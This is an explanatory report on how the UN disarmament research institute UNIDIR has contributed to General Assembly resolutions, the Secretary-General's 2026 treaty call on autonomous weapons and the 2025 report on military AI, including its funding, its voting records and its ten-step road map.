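# UNIDIR's role in UN General Assembly and Secretary-General processes on military AI

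## UNIDIR and the General Assembly's disarmament work

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is part of the UN and based in Geneva. It studies weapons, arms control and international security, publishes its findings, trains diplomats and hosts meetings. It has no vote in any UN body and does not negotiate. UN member states have passed a series of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and another series on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. UNIDIR has submitted written evidence, briefed delegations and hosted discussions while states drafted these resolutions. Over the same years, the Secretary-General has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. To judge UNIDIR's contribution, readers need to know what kind of body it is, how the Assembly works through a subject from year to year, and who funds the institute.

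### An autonomous institute

According to the United Nations, France proposed UNIDIR in 1978. The UN opened the institute in 1980 as an interim arrangement within its training institute, UNITAR. Two years later the Assembly made it autonomous and told the Secretary-General's board of disarmament advisers to draft a statute. According to the Secretary-General's background paper on that draft, United Nations (1984), the Assembly's budget advisers found the clauses on money vague, and the Assembly sent the text back for another year. The statute is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), a resolution passed on 17 December 1984 by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

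The General Assembly set up UNIDIR, and article I of the institute's statute defines it as an autonomous institution that carries out independent research and works closely with the UN's disarmament department. Its aims under article II include helping all states take an informed part in disarmament efforts and assisting ongoing negotiations through "objective and factual studies and analyses".

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters governs the institute. The Secretary-General appoints its members, 15 in 2026, as experts in their personal capacity. They mostly advise the Secretary-General on disarmament, but they also serve as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees, which sets the institute's general directives and adopts its work programme and budget. The Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the Board. Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021, according to UNIDIR's website.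 Article IV of UNIDIR's statute, also on the website, forbids the Director and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or any authority outside the UN. The institute had 77 full-time-equivalent positions in 2025, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). The largest unit was the security and technology programme, which covers AI and had 20.5 of those positions.

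UNIDIR is separate from the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a department of the Secretariat, the UN's civil service. UNODA reports to the Secretary-General through the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu. The *Evaluation of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2019), by the UN's internal oversight office (OIOS), summarizes UNODA's job as supporting and facilitating member states' work on disarmament. UNODA officials collect states' views, help prepare the Secretary-General's reports and service the meetings. The office has its own section in the UN programme budget, *Section 4 Disarmament*. UNIDIR publishes studies under its own name and has to raise most of the money for them. The two bodies run a yearly course for Geneva diplomats together, and UNODA transferred $191,020 to UNIDIR in 2025. Still, a Secretary-General's report on military AI is not a UNIDIR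 report, even if it contains a text that UNIDIR submitted.

### From draft resolution to report

The Assembly opens a new session each September, and its First Committee, where all 193 member states discuss disarmament and international security, starts work in October. One state or a small group drafts a resolution, circulates it, looks for co-sponsors and changes the wording to win over doubtful states. The committee usually votes on the draft by early November. If it passes, the same states vote on it again in the full Assembly, normally in December.

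Many of these resolutions ask the Secretary-General to seek views and report to the next session. UNODA then invites written submissions from states and, where the resolution provides for it, from international organizations, the Red Cross, companies, universities and campaign groups. The report summarizes the states' views, reprints submissions in annexes and ends with the Secretary-General's conclusions. It normally appears in the summer, early enough for the sponsors to cite it in the next draft resolution in the autumn.

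UNIDIR has no vote, but it can be useful at several points in that year. Sponsors want facts while they draft, and smaller delegations want help working out a position before they reply. UNIDIR says its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people to Geneva in 2025 and another 6,000 online, gave participants a chance to refine their responses to the Secretary-General's call for views on military AI.

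None of this obliges a state to change what its armed forces do, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments on such matters. A state may vote for a resolution and then disregard it, and no state has to answer a call for views. The Assembly does have authority within the UN, where it adopts the budget, gives the Secretary-General tasks, and creates or merges UN bodies. In September 2026, for example, the United Nations announced that the Assembly had approved the merger of the UN's staff college into UNITAR from January 2027. The Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. It did so in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the United States, Russia and others voted against holding the conference. That treaty binds only the states that have joined it.

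In resolution 79/73, the General Assembly called on the Secretary-General to assess UNIDIR's financial needs. UNODA carried out the assessment and found that the institute needed five more regular-budget posts, at a cost of $1.3 million. The UN's funding crisis followed in 2025. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), UNIDIR's trustees agreed with its Director that 2026 was probably not the time to ask for the money.

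### Autonomous weapons and military AI

This cycle includes two lines of resolutions. The older one, which began in 2023, concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems. Most people take these to be weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have argued for years over an exact definition. The other, which the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea have led since 2024, concerns AI in the military domain as a whole, including intelligence, logistics and decision support. An AI program that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, is a military use of AI but is not usually considered an autonomous weapon. A drone that uses AI to select and attack targets by itself falls under both subjects.

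States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, long before the General Assembly took up the subject. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) now does this work by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The Assembly needs only a majority. States that want to move faster therefore find it attractive, while it is suspect to those that want to keep the subject in Geneva, where the main military powers can block what they dislike. UNIDIR works in both Geneva and New York and lists the autonomous weapons process among those it supports with expertise.

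### Supplying, endorsing, influencing

People who write about UNIDIR's "role" in these processes may mean any of three quite different things.

*Supplying research* means giving decision-makers findings, data or a set of options. In 2026 Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR briefed the Advisory Board on confidence-building measures for military AI, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, meant to reduce mistrust between states. The briefing informed the Board members without committing anyone to anything. Puscas drew on experience from cybersecurity, space and biological security, and on surveys of which measures states thought politically viable.

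Endorsing a policy means saying in one's own name that states should adopt it. The Secretary-General did this in 2023 by calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's trustees, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, came close two years later. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) recalls the Secretary-General's view that international law should ban machines that can take lives without human control, and adds the Board's own warning about such weapons. But the Board's members wrote that passage as the Secretary-General's advisers, so it should not be read as UNIDIR's position. UNIDIR itself sometimes comes close to endorsing a policy. At the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2026, it launched a proposed framework for how companies should behave, which goes beyond supplying facts but does not tell states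 what to sign.

*Influencing an outcome* means that a text or decision came out differently because of what UNIDIR did. This is by far the hardest of the three to establish. In a fairly strong example from outside AI, UNIDIR reports that its research on small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to change the scope of the UN Register of Conventional Arms. UNIDIR was technical adviser to the expert group on the Register, so there is a visible route from the research to the proposal, although a proposal does not itself change the Register. UNIDIR also says that the outcome statement of a conference on explosive weapons in populated areas echoed its recommendations. This is weaker evidence, because conference drafters and researchers working on the same problem may well reach the same advice independently.

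### Who pays

UNIDIR's revenue fell to $12.7 million in 2025 from $14.3 million the year before. A subvention from the regular UN budget supplied $786,422 of the 2025 total, about 6 per cent. The trustees had asked the UN to cover a third of the 1985 budget, the first under UNIDIR's statute. The 2025 subvention paid the salaries of the Director and the Executive Officer. It also funded three events in countries outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups. After a 20 per cent cut for 2026, the subvention no longer covers even the two salaries.

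The rest comes mainly from voluntary contributions. UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and states from every UN region. The only year with more donors was 2024, when UNIDIR (2025) reported a record number. Contributions vary widely in size, as a selection from UNIDIR's accounts shows.

| Donor | Contribution in 2025 (US dollars) | Share of voluntary contributions before refunds |
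|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2,026,287 | 17.8% |
| Germany | 1,966,585 | 17.3% |
| Netherlands | 575,000 | 5.1% |
| Republic of Korea | 453,400 | 4.0% |
| United Kingdom | 388,085 | 3.4% |
| Microsoft | 250,000 | 2.2% |
| France | 201,266 | 1.8% |
| United States | 149,589 | 1.3% |
| Russia | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| China | 20,000 | 0.2% |

The European Union and European governments other than Russia's together gave about 82 per cent. The five permanent members of the Security Council gave less than 8 per cent in total. In the same year, UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States, twice what it received from that country.

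Donors also restrict how UNIDIR spends most of their money. In 2025 they tied 44 per cent of donor revenue to specific work (tight earmarking) and 49 per cent to a programme (soft earmarking), and left 7 per cent unrestricted. The tightly earmarked share had been 59 per cent in 2024, so the institute gained slightly more freedom over its spending.

This might cause concern because the two governments that led the military AI resolutions fund an institute that submits evidence on military AI. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, also funds it. In a study of UN finance, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that earmarking has led many UN bodies to attend more to the preferences of donors, especially Western ones, than to needs on the ground. (The foundation itself gave UNIDIR $10,000 in 2025.) A funder can have an effect without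 asking for a particular conclusion, by paying for work on one subject and leaving another without staff, or by ending its funding. UNIDIR had to return almost $1.4 million to the original donor of its database of national measures under the Biological Weapons Convention.

UNIDIR answers concerns about donor influence by pointing to its statute and the breadth of its support. The statute bans taking instructions from governments and also restricts gifts: the Director may accept unrestricted money, or money for an activity that the Board has approved, but anything else needs the Board's consent. The donors also disagree with one another. Russia, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea all contribute, but Russia voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI that the other two led. A researcher would therefore have trouble reaching a conclusion that pleased every funder. This argument is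 weaker than the number 44 suggests, however, because the Dutch and Korean contributions together were ten times the Russian one, and most of the money comes from governments that are close allies or neighbours of one another.

UNIDIR's accounts are good evidence that it depends on its donors and that they influence which subjects it can afford to study. They are not evidence that anyone altered a finding. Nor do they establish that Dutch, Korean or Microsoft money paid for work on AI, since UNIDIR lists contributions by donor and not by project. A better test of influence on its findings would be to compare UNIDIR's texts on military AI with the positions of the governments that fund it and see where they differ.

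Pressure on UNIDIR could also come from within the UN. The statute's ban on outside instructions does not cover the rest of the organization, so there UNIDIR has to rely on the general grant of autonomy in article I. This matters for military AI because the Secretary-General, who appoints the Director, has a declared policy on it. The news site PassBlue (2025) posted a list of reform ideas that included merging UNIDIR with UNITAR, the body it left in the 1980s. In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed instead to consolidate UNIDIR into UNODA, and promised to respect its research independence. A joint task force of the two bodies then proposed a milder plan, which starts with coordinated planning and shared support services and moves towards "a more integrated model" from 2028. The trustees endorsed that plan in June 2026, after stressing again that UNIDIR must keep its autonomy.

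## The 2026 treaty call and the autonomous weapons resolutions

Secretary-General António Guterres set out his policy on autonomous weapons in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief to help states prepare for a 2024 UN summit. He launched it on 20 July 2023, according to *A New Agenda for Peace and the road to disarmament*, a review by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups. In UN usage, such an instrument is a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty.

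The treaty he proposes has two tiers. States would ban machines that can take lives without human control and regulate other autonomous weapons.

On 5 October 2023 Guterres repeated the call jointly with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Computer Weekly reported that they urged world leaders to open negotiations on clear prohibitions and restrictions and to conclude them by 2026. They argued that clear red lines would benefit every state. Some later news reports wrongly give 2026 as the date for starting the negotiations.

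The call therefore came from Guterres, with Spoljaric's support, and not from the General Assembly or UNIDIR. UNIDIR's Director does have a regular channel to the Secretary-General as an *ex officio* member of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, according to UNODA. But in 2022 the Board had begun a two-year programme on global military spending at Guterres's request, the United Nations reported that August. The Board was therefore working mainly on another subject while he prepared the brief, although this does not rule out informal advice.

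### Four resolutions

States first voted on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly a few months after the brief appeared. In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), they asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the problems these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report within a year, but they did not call for negotiations. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, a figure given in a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

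A year later, UN General Assembly resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), set up two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. Including all UN members mattered because about a third of them have not joined the CCW. The resolution also accommodated states that wanted to protect the Geneva talks. It provided for the consultations to support the work of the CCW's expert group (GGE), invited the group's chair to brief participants, and urged the group to finish its own task, preferably by the end of 2025. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

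The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It did not create a new meeting or request a new report.

The 2026 draft went further, calling for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

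The First Committee figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and Løvold.

| First Committee vote | Later resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
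| 1 November 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 November 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 November 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 29 October 2026 | (2026 draft) | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Small changes in these totals mean little, since some delegations miss votes. Five states, including Botswana and Grenada, were not counted in favour in committee in 2024 but voted yes in the Assembly a month later. Which states voted against is more informative. In the 2023 committee vote, the five opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. In 2026 there were still five, but they now included the United States, the world's strongest military power, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

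The majorities behind these resolutions did not vote for the Secretary-General's treaty, and none of the first three resolutions adopts his deadline. In 2024 states *noted* his calls to conclude negotiations urgently, and in 2025 they noted his calls to *commence* them and his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. In UN drafting, to note a call is to acknowledge it without agreeing to it. The 2026 phrase is stronger, but it refers to "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines.

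### The 2024 report and its contributors

The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), document A/79/88, is the report that states requested in 2023. UNODA sent out the invitations on 1 February 2024 and reproduced the replies that arrived by 25 May. The annexes fill 160 of the report's 179 pages.

In their replies, states disagreed about the basic terms. Several thought they could begin negotiating a treaty without an agreed definition. Some wanted to drop the word "lethal", because whether a weapon kills depends on how soldiers use it. Several wanted to leave out certain air and missile defence systems, which armed forces have used for decades without legal controversy.

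States agreed more on human control. Many stressed that people must keep control over the use of force, and several added that nominal input, such as an action that has no real effect on which target the machine selects, would not count. They also said that real control requires enough information about the weapon and the place where it is being used, and the ability to restrict the types of target, limit the area and duration of an attack, and switch the system off. But the report records the objection that no single standard of control would suit every weapon.

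Forty-three states replied individually, including China, Russia, the United States and the State of Palestine, and others joined two group replies. The European Union replied separately. The second annex contains a reply from the ICRC and 28 from civil society, including Amnesty International and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which, like UNIDIR, trains diplomats.

UNIDIR is not among the contributors in the 2024 annexes, so they do not support the idea that its evidence helped to produce this report. The annexes may not include every reply, because UNODA undertook to post late ones on its website. The invitation extended to the scientific community but did not name UN bodies. UNIDIR did submit a text a year later for the report on military AI.

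### The Scenario Compendium

UNIDIR's research on autonomous weapons reached delegations by other routes. The most substantial recent example is *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a collection of battlefield scenarios involving these weapons, published in June 2026. Giacomo Persi Paoli heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, where Puscas and Afina are researchers.

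UNIDIR (2026) described the project in advance as a neutral technical resource for states. The scenarios cover air, land and naval warfare, both between and within states. Each comes with questions about whether using an autonomous weapon in those circumstances would comply with humanitarian law.

An invented example (not from the compendium) shows how such an exercise works. An officer launches a drone to find and destroy air-defence radars within a ten-kilometre square over the next three hours. After two hours, the drone detects a radar that the enemy has moved next to a clinic. The radar is a lawful target, but the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The officer weighed the two before the radar was near the clinic. A group of lawyers and officers can discuss whether the officer should have set a smaller area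 or a shorter time, whether the drone needed to be able to recognise a clinic, and whether someone should have been able to call off the attack. States listed these kinds of limit in 2024 as elements of human control, but participants in the exercise have to decide how much of each would have been enough.

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that a defence ministry could test its tactics and rules of engagement against the scenarios. They also see a use in international talks, where the scenarios could help states that lack the means to model such situations themselves and give delegations a common reference for comparing how they interpret the law. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), a UNIDIR commentary published on 3 July, also presents the compendium as a reference tool for states still working out their policies.

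The paper is an example of supplying research, in the sense used in the first section, and it states that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of UNIDIR or the UN. Governments that favour a treaty could use the scenarios to look for gaps in existing law, while those that oppose one could use them to show how existing law already gives an answer.

UNIDIR's compendium can have had only a limited effect on the main text on autonomous weapons, because delegates had been drafting that text since 2024 and finished it about two months after the compendium appeared. Several of the questions they left open concern how the law applies in practice, so the compendium may be more useful in the next round.

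### The text agreed in September 2026

In November 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE its mandate, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". CCW (2025) reproduces the full text. The last phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines to work on the same document. As Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out, the mandate did not authorize them to negotiate a new protocol.

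Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and later revised it. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

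In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the elements include a description of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. He thanked UNODA by name for its help and the United Nations in general for its contributions, but did not mention UNIDIR. The speech gives no sign that UNIDIR's work shaped the text, though a speech of thanks is weak evidence of who contributed.

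Delegations differed over how much they had achieved. The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgment and the agreed description, which the group had sought for years. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to exercise human control. France was more satisfied because it saw both prohibitions and regulations in the text, but it listed several matters still to settle, including whether a modified weapon needs a new legal review and how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission.

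### A new treaty or existing law

All these governments accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia, which opposes new rules most firmly, told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with that law. But it objects to common rules about what control requires, and believes each state should decide on the forms and methods of control for itself. Russia added that it had heard no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

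The United States preferred to clarify how existing rules apply. It proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice, which would also serve as a confidence-building measure. India wanted more time for discussion because the technology is changing quickly, and warned against rules that would stigmatize the technology or hinder legitimate research.

Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same legal starting point. It argued that if each government interprets the law in its own way, the resulting differences will undermine the law. Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped to found Stop Killer Robots, adds that these weapons raise ethical and security concerns as well as legal ones and that armed forces are reportedly using them already. Clarifying existing rules could not resolve an ethical objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, because the objection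 would remain even if the machine complied perfectly with the law.

The supporters of a treaty seem to have the stronger legal argument. A duty to keep human control means little if each state decides alone what counts as control, because other states then have no shared standard for calling a particular use unlawful. The case for relying on existing law is stronger on practical grounds, because some of the governments most reluctant to join a treaty are developing the weapons. India and South Korea both stressed the need to keep the major military powers in the process.

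States' positions also divide less neatly than their votes. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against taking the subject out of the CCW. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with non-binding parts. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, of which 70 belonged to the CCW and so could take part in its decisions. The next month, more than twice as many states, 163, supported the First Committee draft.

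### The Review Conference and the missed deadline

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with the text at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

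Nearly 100 countries backed binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but that was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the last night. On Friday afternoon, the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning, it called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

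Løvold is an advocate, and much of the account concerns a closed meeting, but an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms the outcome. States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The Associated Press describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. States have missed the deadline whether it was for starting negotiations or concluding a treaty, since they agreed to neither.

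States that still want a treaty can continue in the CCW for two more years, where Russia or the United States can block a binding text again, or they can take the issue elsewhere, as Løvold urges. The General Assembly could convene a negotiating conference by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. But Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against moving the subject out of the CCW. South Africa's warning is awkward for the treaty's supporters because South Africa is one of them.

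## UNIDIR's submission to the 2025 report on military AI

UNIDIR took a more visible part in the General Assembly's work on military AI than in its work on autonomous weapons. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first in the series led by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea. In its reply in the Secretary-General's subsequent report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025, A/80/78), Germany said it belonged to the core group of co-sponsors. Russia voted against the resolution, but in a reply in April 2025 it welcomed the adoption and argued that the CCW's expert group was the best place to discuss the subject.

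In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle. They asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges it poses for peace and security, summarize those views, and catalogue existing and emerging proposals for rules. In a separate paragraph, they asked him to invite views from outside government and include them in an annex.

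States wanted the report to have a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Austria explained that the UN was already discussing those weapons elsewhere, and the United Kingdom made a similar point. Egypt and Mexico were unhappy with the separation. Egypt called autonomous weapons the most pressing threat among military uses of AI, and Mexico wanted them to be integral to the same discussion.

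### Research before the resolution

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, UNIDIR's submission to the report by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, lists UNIDIR studies going back to 2020. The earliest cover AI in military decision-making and the difficulty of understanding or predicting what an AI system will do. A 2021 study deals with faulty data. In 2023 UNIDIR published a survey of military uses of AI other than weapons, a study of risks and possible confidence-building measures, and a comparison of the AI principles that states had adopted for defence.

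The 2024 papers were more closely tied to the diplomatic process. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) is a policy brief written to support preparations for that September's REAIM summit in Seoul. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) analyses that year's regional consultations on responsible military AI. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea started the REAIM summits before taking the subject to the Assembly, and Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the summits with building momentum for the resolution.

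UNIDIR's researchers also had contact with officials through UNODA. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper UNODA published in June 2024 with funding from the Korean foreign ministry, Unal and Richard (2024) thank Afina and Persi Paoli for their contributions at a conference run by the UN and the Republic of Korea. The researchers therefore knew the officials working on the subject, and wrote for a summit that one of the resolution's leading sponsors was about to host. But an acknowledgement and a summit brief do not show that anyone used UNIDIR's research to draft the resolution. Successive drafts, or an account by one of the sponsors, would be better evidence. UNIDIR itself claims that it helped to initiate and shape international *discussions*, which is easier to support than a claim about the resolution's text.

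### Helping states to reply

UNODA sent the invitations on 12 February 2025 and set a deadline of 11 April. UNIDIR prepared a briefing note to help states formulate their views in time (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). The note, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), offers background, points for governments to consider and a reading list of UNIDIR and other publications. UNIDIR hoped the note would lead to a report with a diverse and geographically representative range of views.

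The replies fell short of that hope. Thirty-one states replied by the deadline, 15 of them European, counting Russia. Egypt was the only African state. The United States, which had started its own political declaration on military AI, is not listed. Other states may have replied too late to be included in the report.

The briefing note also gave UNIDIR an indirect way to influence the main body of the report. UNODA summarized only what states had written, but states could adopt UNIDIR's ideas in their replies. Mexico may have done so. Its reply discusses armed conflict, peacekeeping and disaster response, and border security separately because AI may affect each differently, and UNIDIR's submission divides military operations in much the same way. However, Mexico does not mention UNIDIR, and governments also borrow from other common texts. Japan and Norway, for example, both wrote that AI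 holds "extraordinary potential to transform every aspect of military affairs", a phrase not in UNIDIR's submission.

UNIDIR held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva in late March 2025, about two weeks before the deadline. The conference gave delegates a chance to refine their replies and provided material for UNIDIR's own. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite a talk from the conference when they discuss AI assurance, which means collecting enough evidence about a system for the authorities to approve its use in a particular setting.

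### What counts as military

UNIDIR's 31-page submission has six authors. It begins with a problem of scope. Some countries use their armed forces only for defence and combat, while others also have them guard borders, help the police or deliver medical supplies. The submission proposes four categories of operation.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Wars between states; wars involving non-state armed groups |
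| Other operations requiring force | Action against pirates, terrorists or insurgents |
| Support to national security | Border security; protecting critical infrastructure |
| Military assistance | Peace operations; disaster relief; search and rescue |

The first category is separate for legal reasons. Humanitarian law governs attacks in an armed conflict, while human rights law usually sets much tighter limits on killing outside one. But an operation can move between categories. If fighting with an insurgent group becomes intense enough, for example, it becomes an armed conflict, and soldiers may then be using the same AI system under different rules. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore doubt that the distinction is practical except for legal assessment.

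UNIDIR argues that a broad scope ensures that no state is left out of the conversation. Egypt wanted a narrower scope, and asked states to concentrate on the military domain, leave wider security matters aside, and give target selection and command priority over logistics. UNIDIR's categories help determine which law applies, but Egypt has a point about priorities, because the categories don't separate uses by how dangerous they are. For example, a program that schedules lorry repairs and one that proposes targets may both belong under armed conflict.

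### Uses and risks

The submission groups the uses of AI under command and control, intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics, training, and administrative or medical support. In command and control, for instance, a program could use a weapon's blast radius, the population density and the time of day to advise a commander whether a strike would be lawful. UNIDIR thinks such tools could strengthen compliance with humanitarian law if officers use them correctly.

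Some of the technological risks come from data. If most of the combatants in a drone's training images are men, its software may mistake a civilian man for a combatant. An intelligence system may flag people as threats for carrying weapons in a region where this is an accepted custom. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it harder to investigate a suspected violation of the law.

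Testing is difficult because a system that works in the desert may fail in snow, and its behaviour may change as it receives new data. An enemy may also interfere with it by corrupting the training data, feeding misleading inputs to a system in use, or sending it so many computationally demanding requests that it slows down. Other attacks extract private data or copy the model. Operators may also trust a system too much or ignore it altogether.

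UNIDIR describes the security risk of "flash wars", in which two opposing AI systems react to each other so quickly that a crisis escalates before commanders can intervene. It also warns of an arms race that encourages armies to skip tests, of armed groups acquiring the technology, and of large-scale disinformation.

UNIDIR's submission raises the legal question of who is responsible when software misclassifies an object and soldiers then attack it unlawfully. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but there are few precedents for reviewing algorithms and data, and a system that keeps learning may need repeated reviews. The submission describes the disagreement over whether existing law is enough without taking a side. The UN has no process for military AI as a whole, and the submission calls regular dialogue on the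 subject urgent.

### The ten-step road map

The first step is the most ambitious. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask UN member states to establish a multilateral process on military AI under UN auspices, which could do five things:

- **Agree core principles.** States could borrow language they have already accepted by consensus in other settings, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the guiding principles of the CCW's expert group. This would save time for working out what the principles mean in military practice.
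- **Develop voluntary norms later.** These could take the form of a code of conduct or a political declaration, with technical documents on matters such as testing. The authors' model is the UN's programme on small arms, which has a separate instrument on tracing weapons.
- **Build confidence.** States could exchange information, notify one another of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, set up joint groups of technical experts, and report accidents and near misses.
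- **Include outsiders.** Companies, academics and civil society would have a regular part in the discussions. A technology company might explain how it tests whether a system is robust, for example.
- **Build capacity.** A coherent programme would help states acquire the skills and institutions to use AI lawfully and to take part in making the rules.

States could do any of these separately, although the authors expect them to work better together.

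In steps 2 and 3, regional bodies such as the African Union would discuss military AI and develop measures suited to local conditions, then share their experience with other regions. The remaining seven steps are for national governments and their armed forces, which could start on all of them without waiting for the UN: adopt a strategy (step 4), create bodies to review projects (5), be open about policy and hold commanders accountable (6), improve data (7), manage each system from design to disposal (8), train personnel (9), and revise military doctrine and rules of engagement (10).

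### Voluntary norms and binding treaties

Persi Paoli and colleagues add that voluntary norms "would not exclude the possibility of states negotiating legally binding instruments" on specific uses, such as AI in autonomous weapons and in the security of information technology. They suggest that a general framework could leave specialist bodies free to concentrate on such subjects.

This is legally correct, because a voluntary norm cannot stop states from concluding a treaty. But the submission does not recommend a treaty, and its statement should not be read as support for the autonomous weapons treaty that the Secretary-General wanted by 2026. It describes an arrangement where voluntary norms cover the whole field of military AI and states remain free to adopt stricter rules for parts of it.

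It is less clear how norms and a treaty would affect each other in practice. Norms could give negotiators agreed language for a later treaty. El Salvador, which ultimately wants binding rules, made a similar argument in its reply, reasoning that the technology is changing faster than the law. But a government that dislikes treaties could cite the norms as proof that nothing more is needed. The small-arms precedent fits either view. States agreed the voluntary programme in 2001 but did not adopt the binding Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms among other weapons, until 2013.

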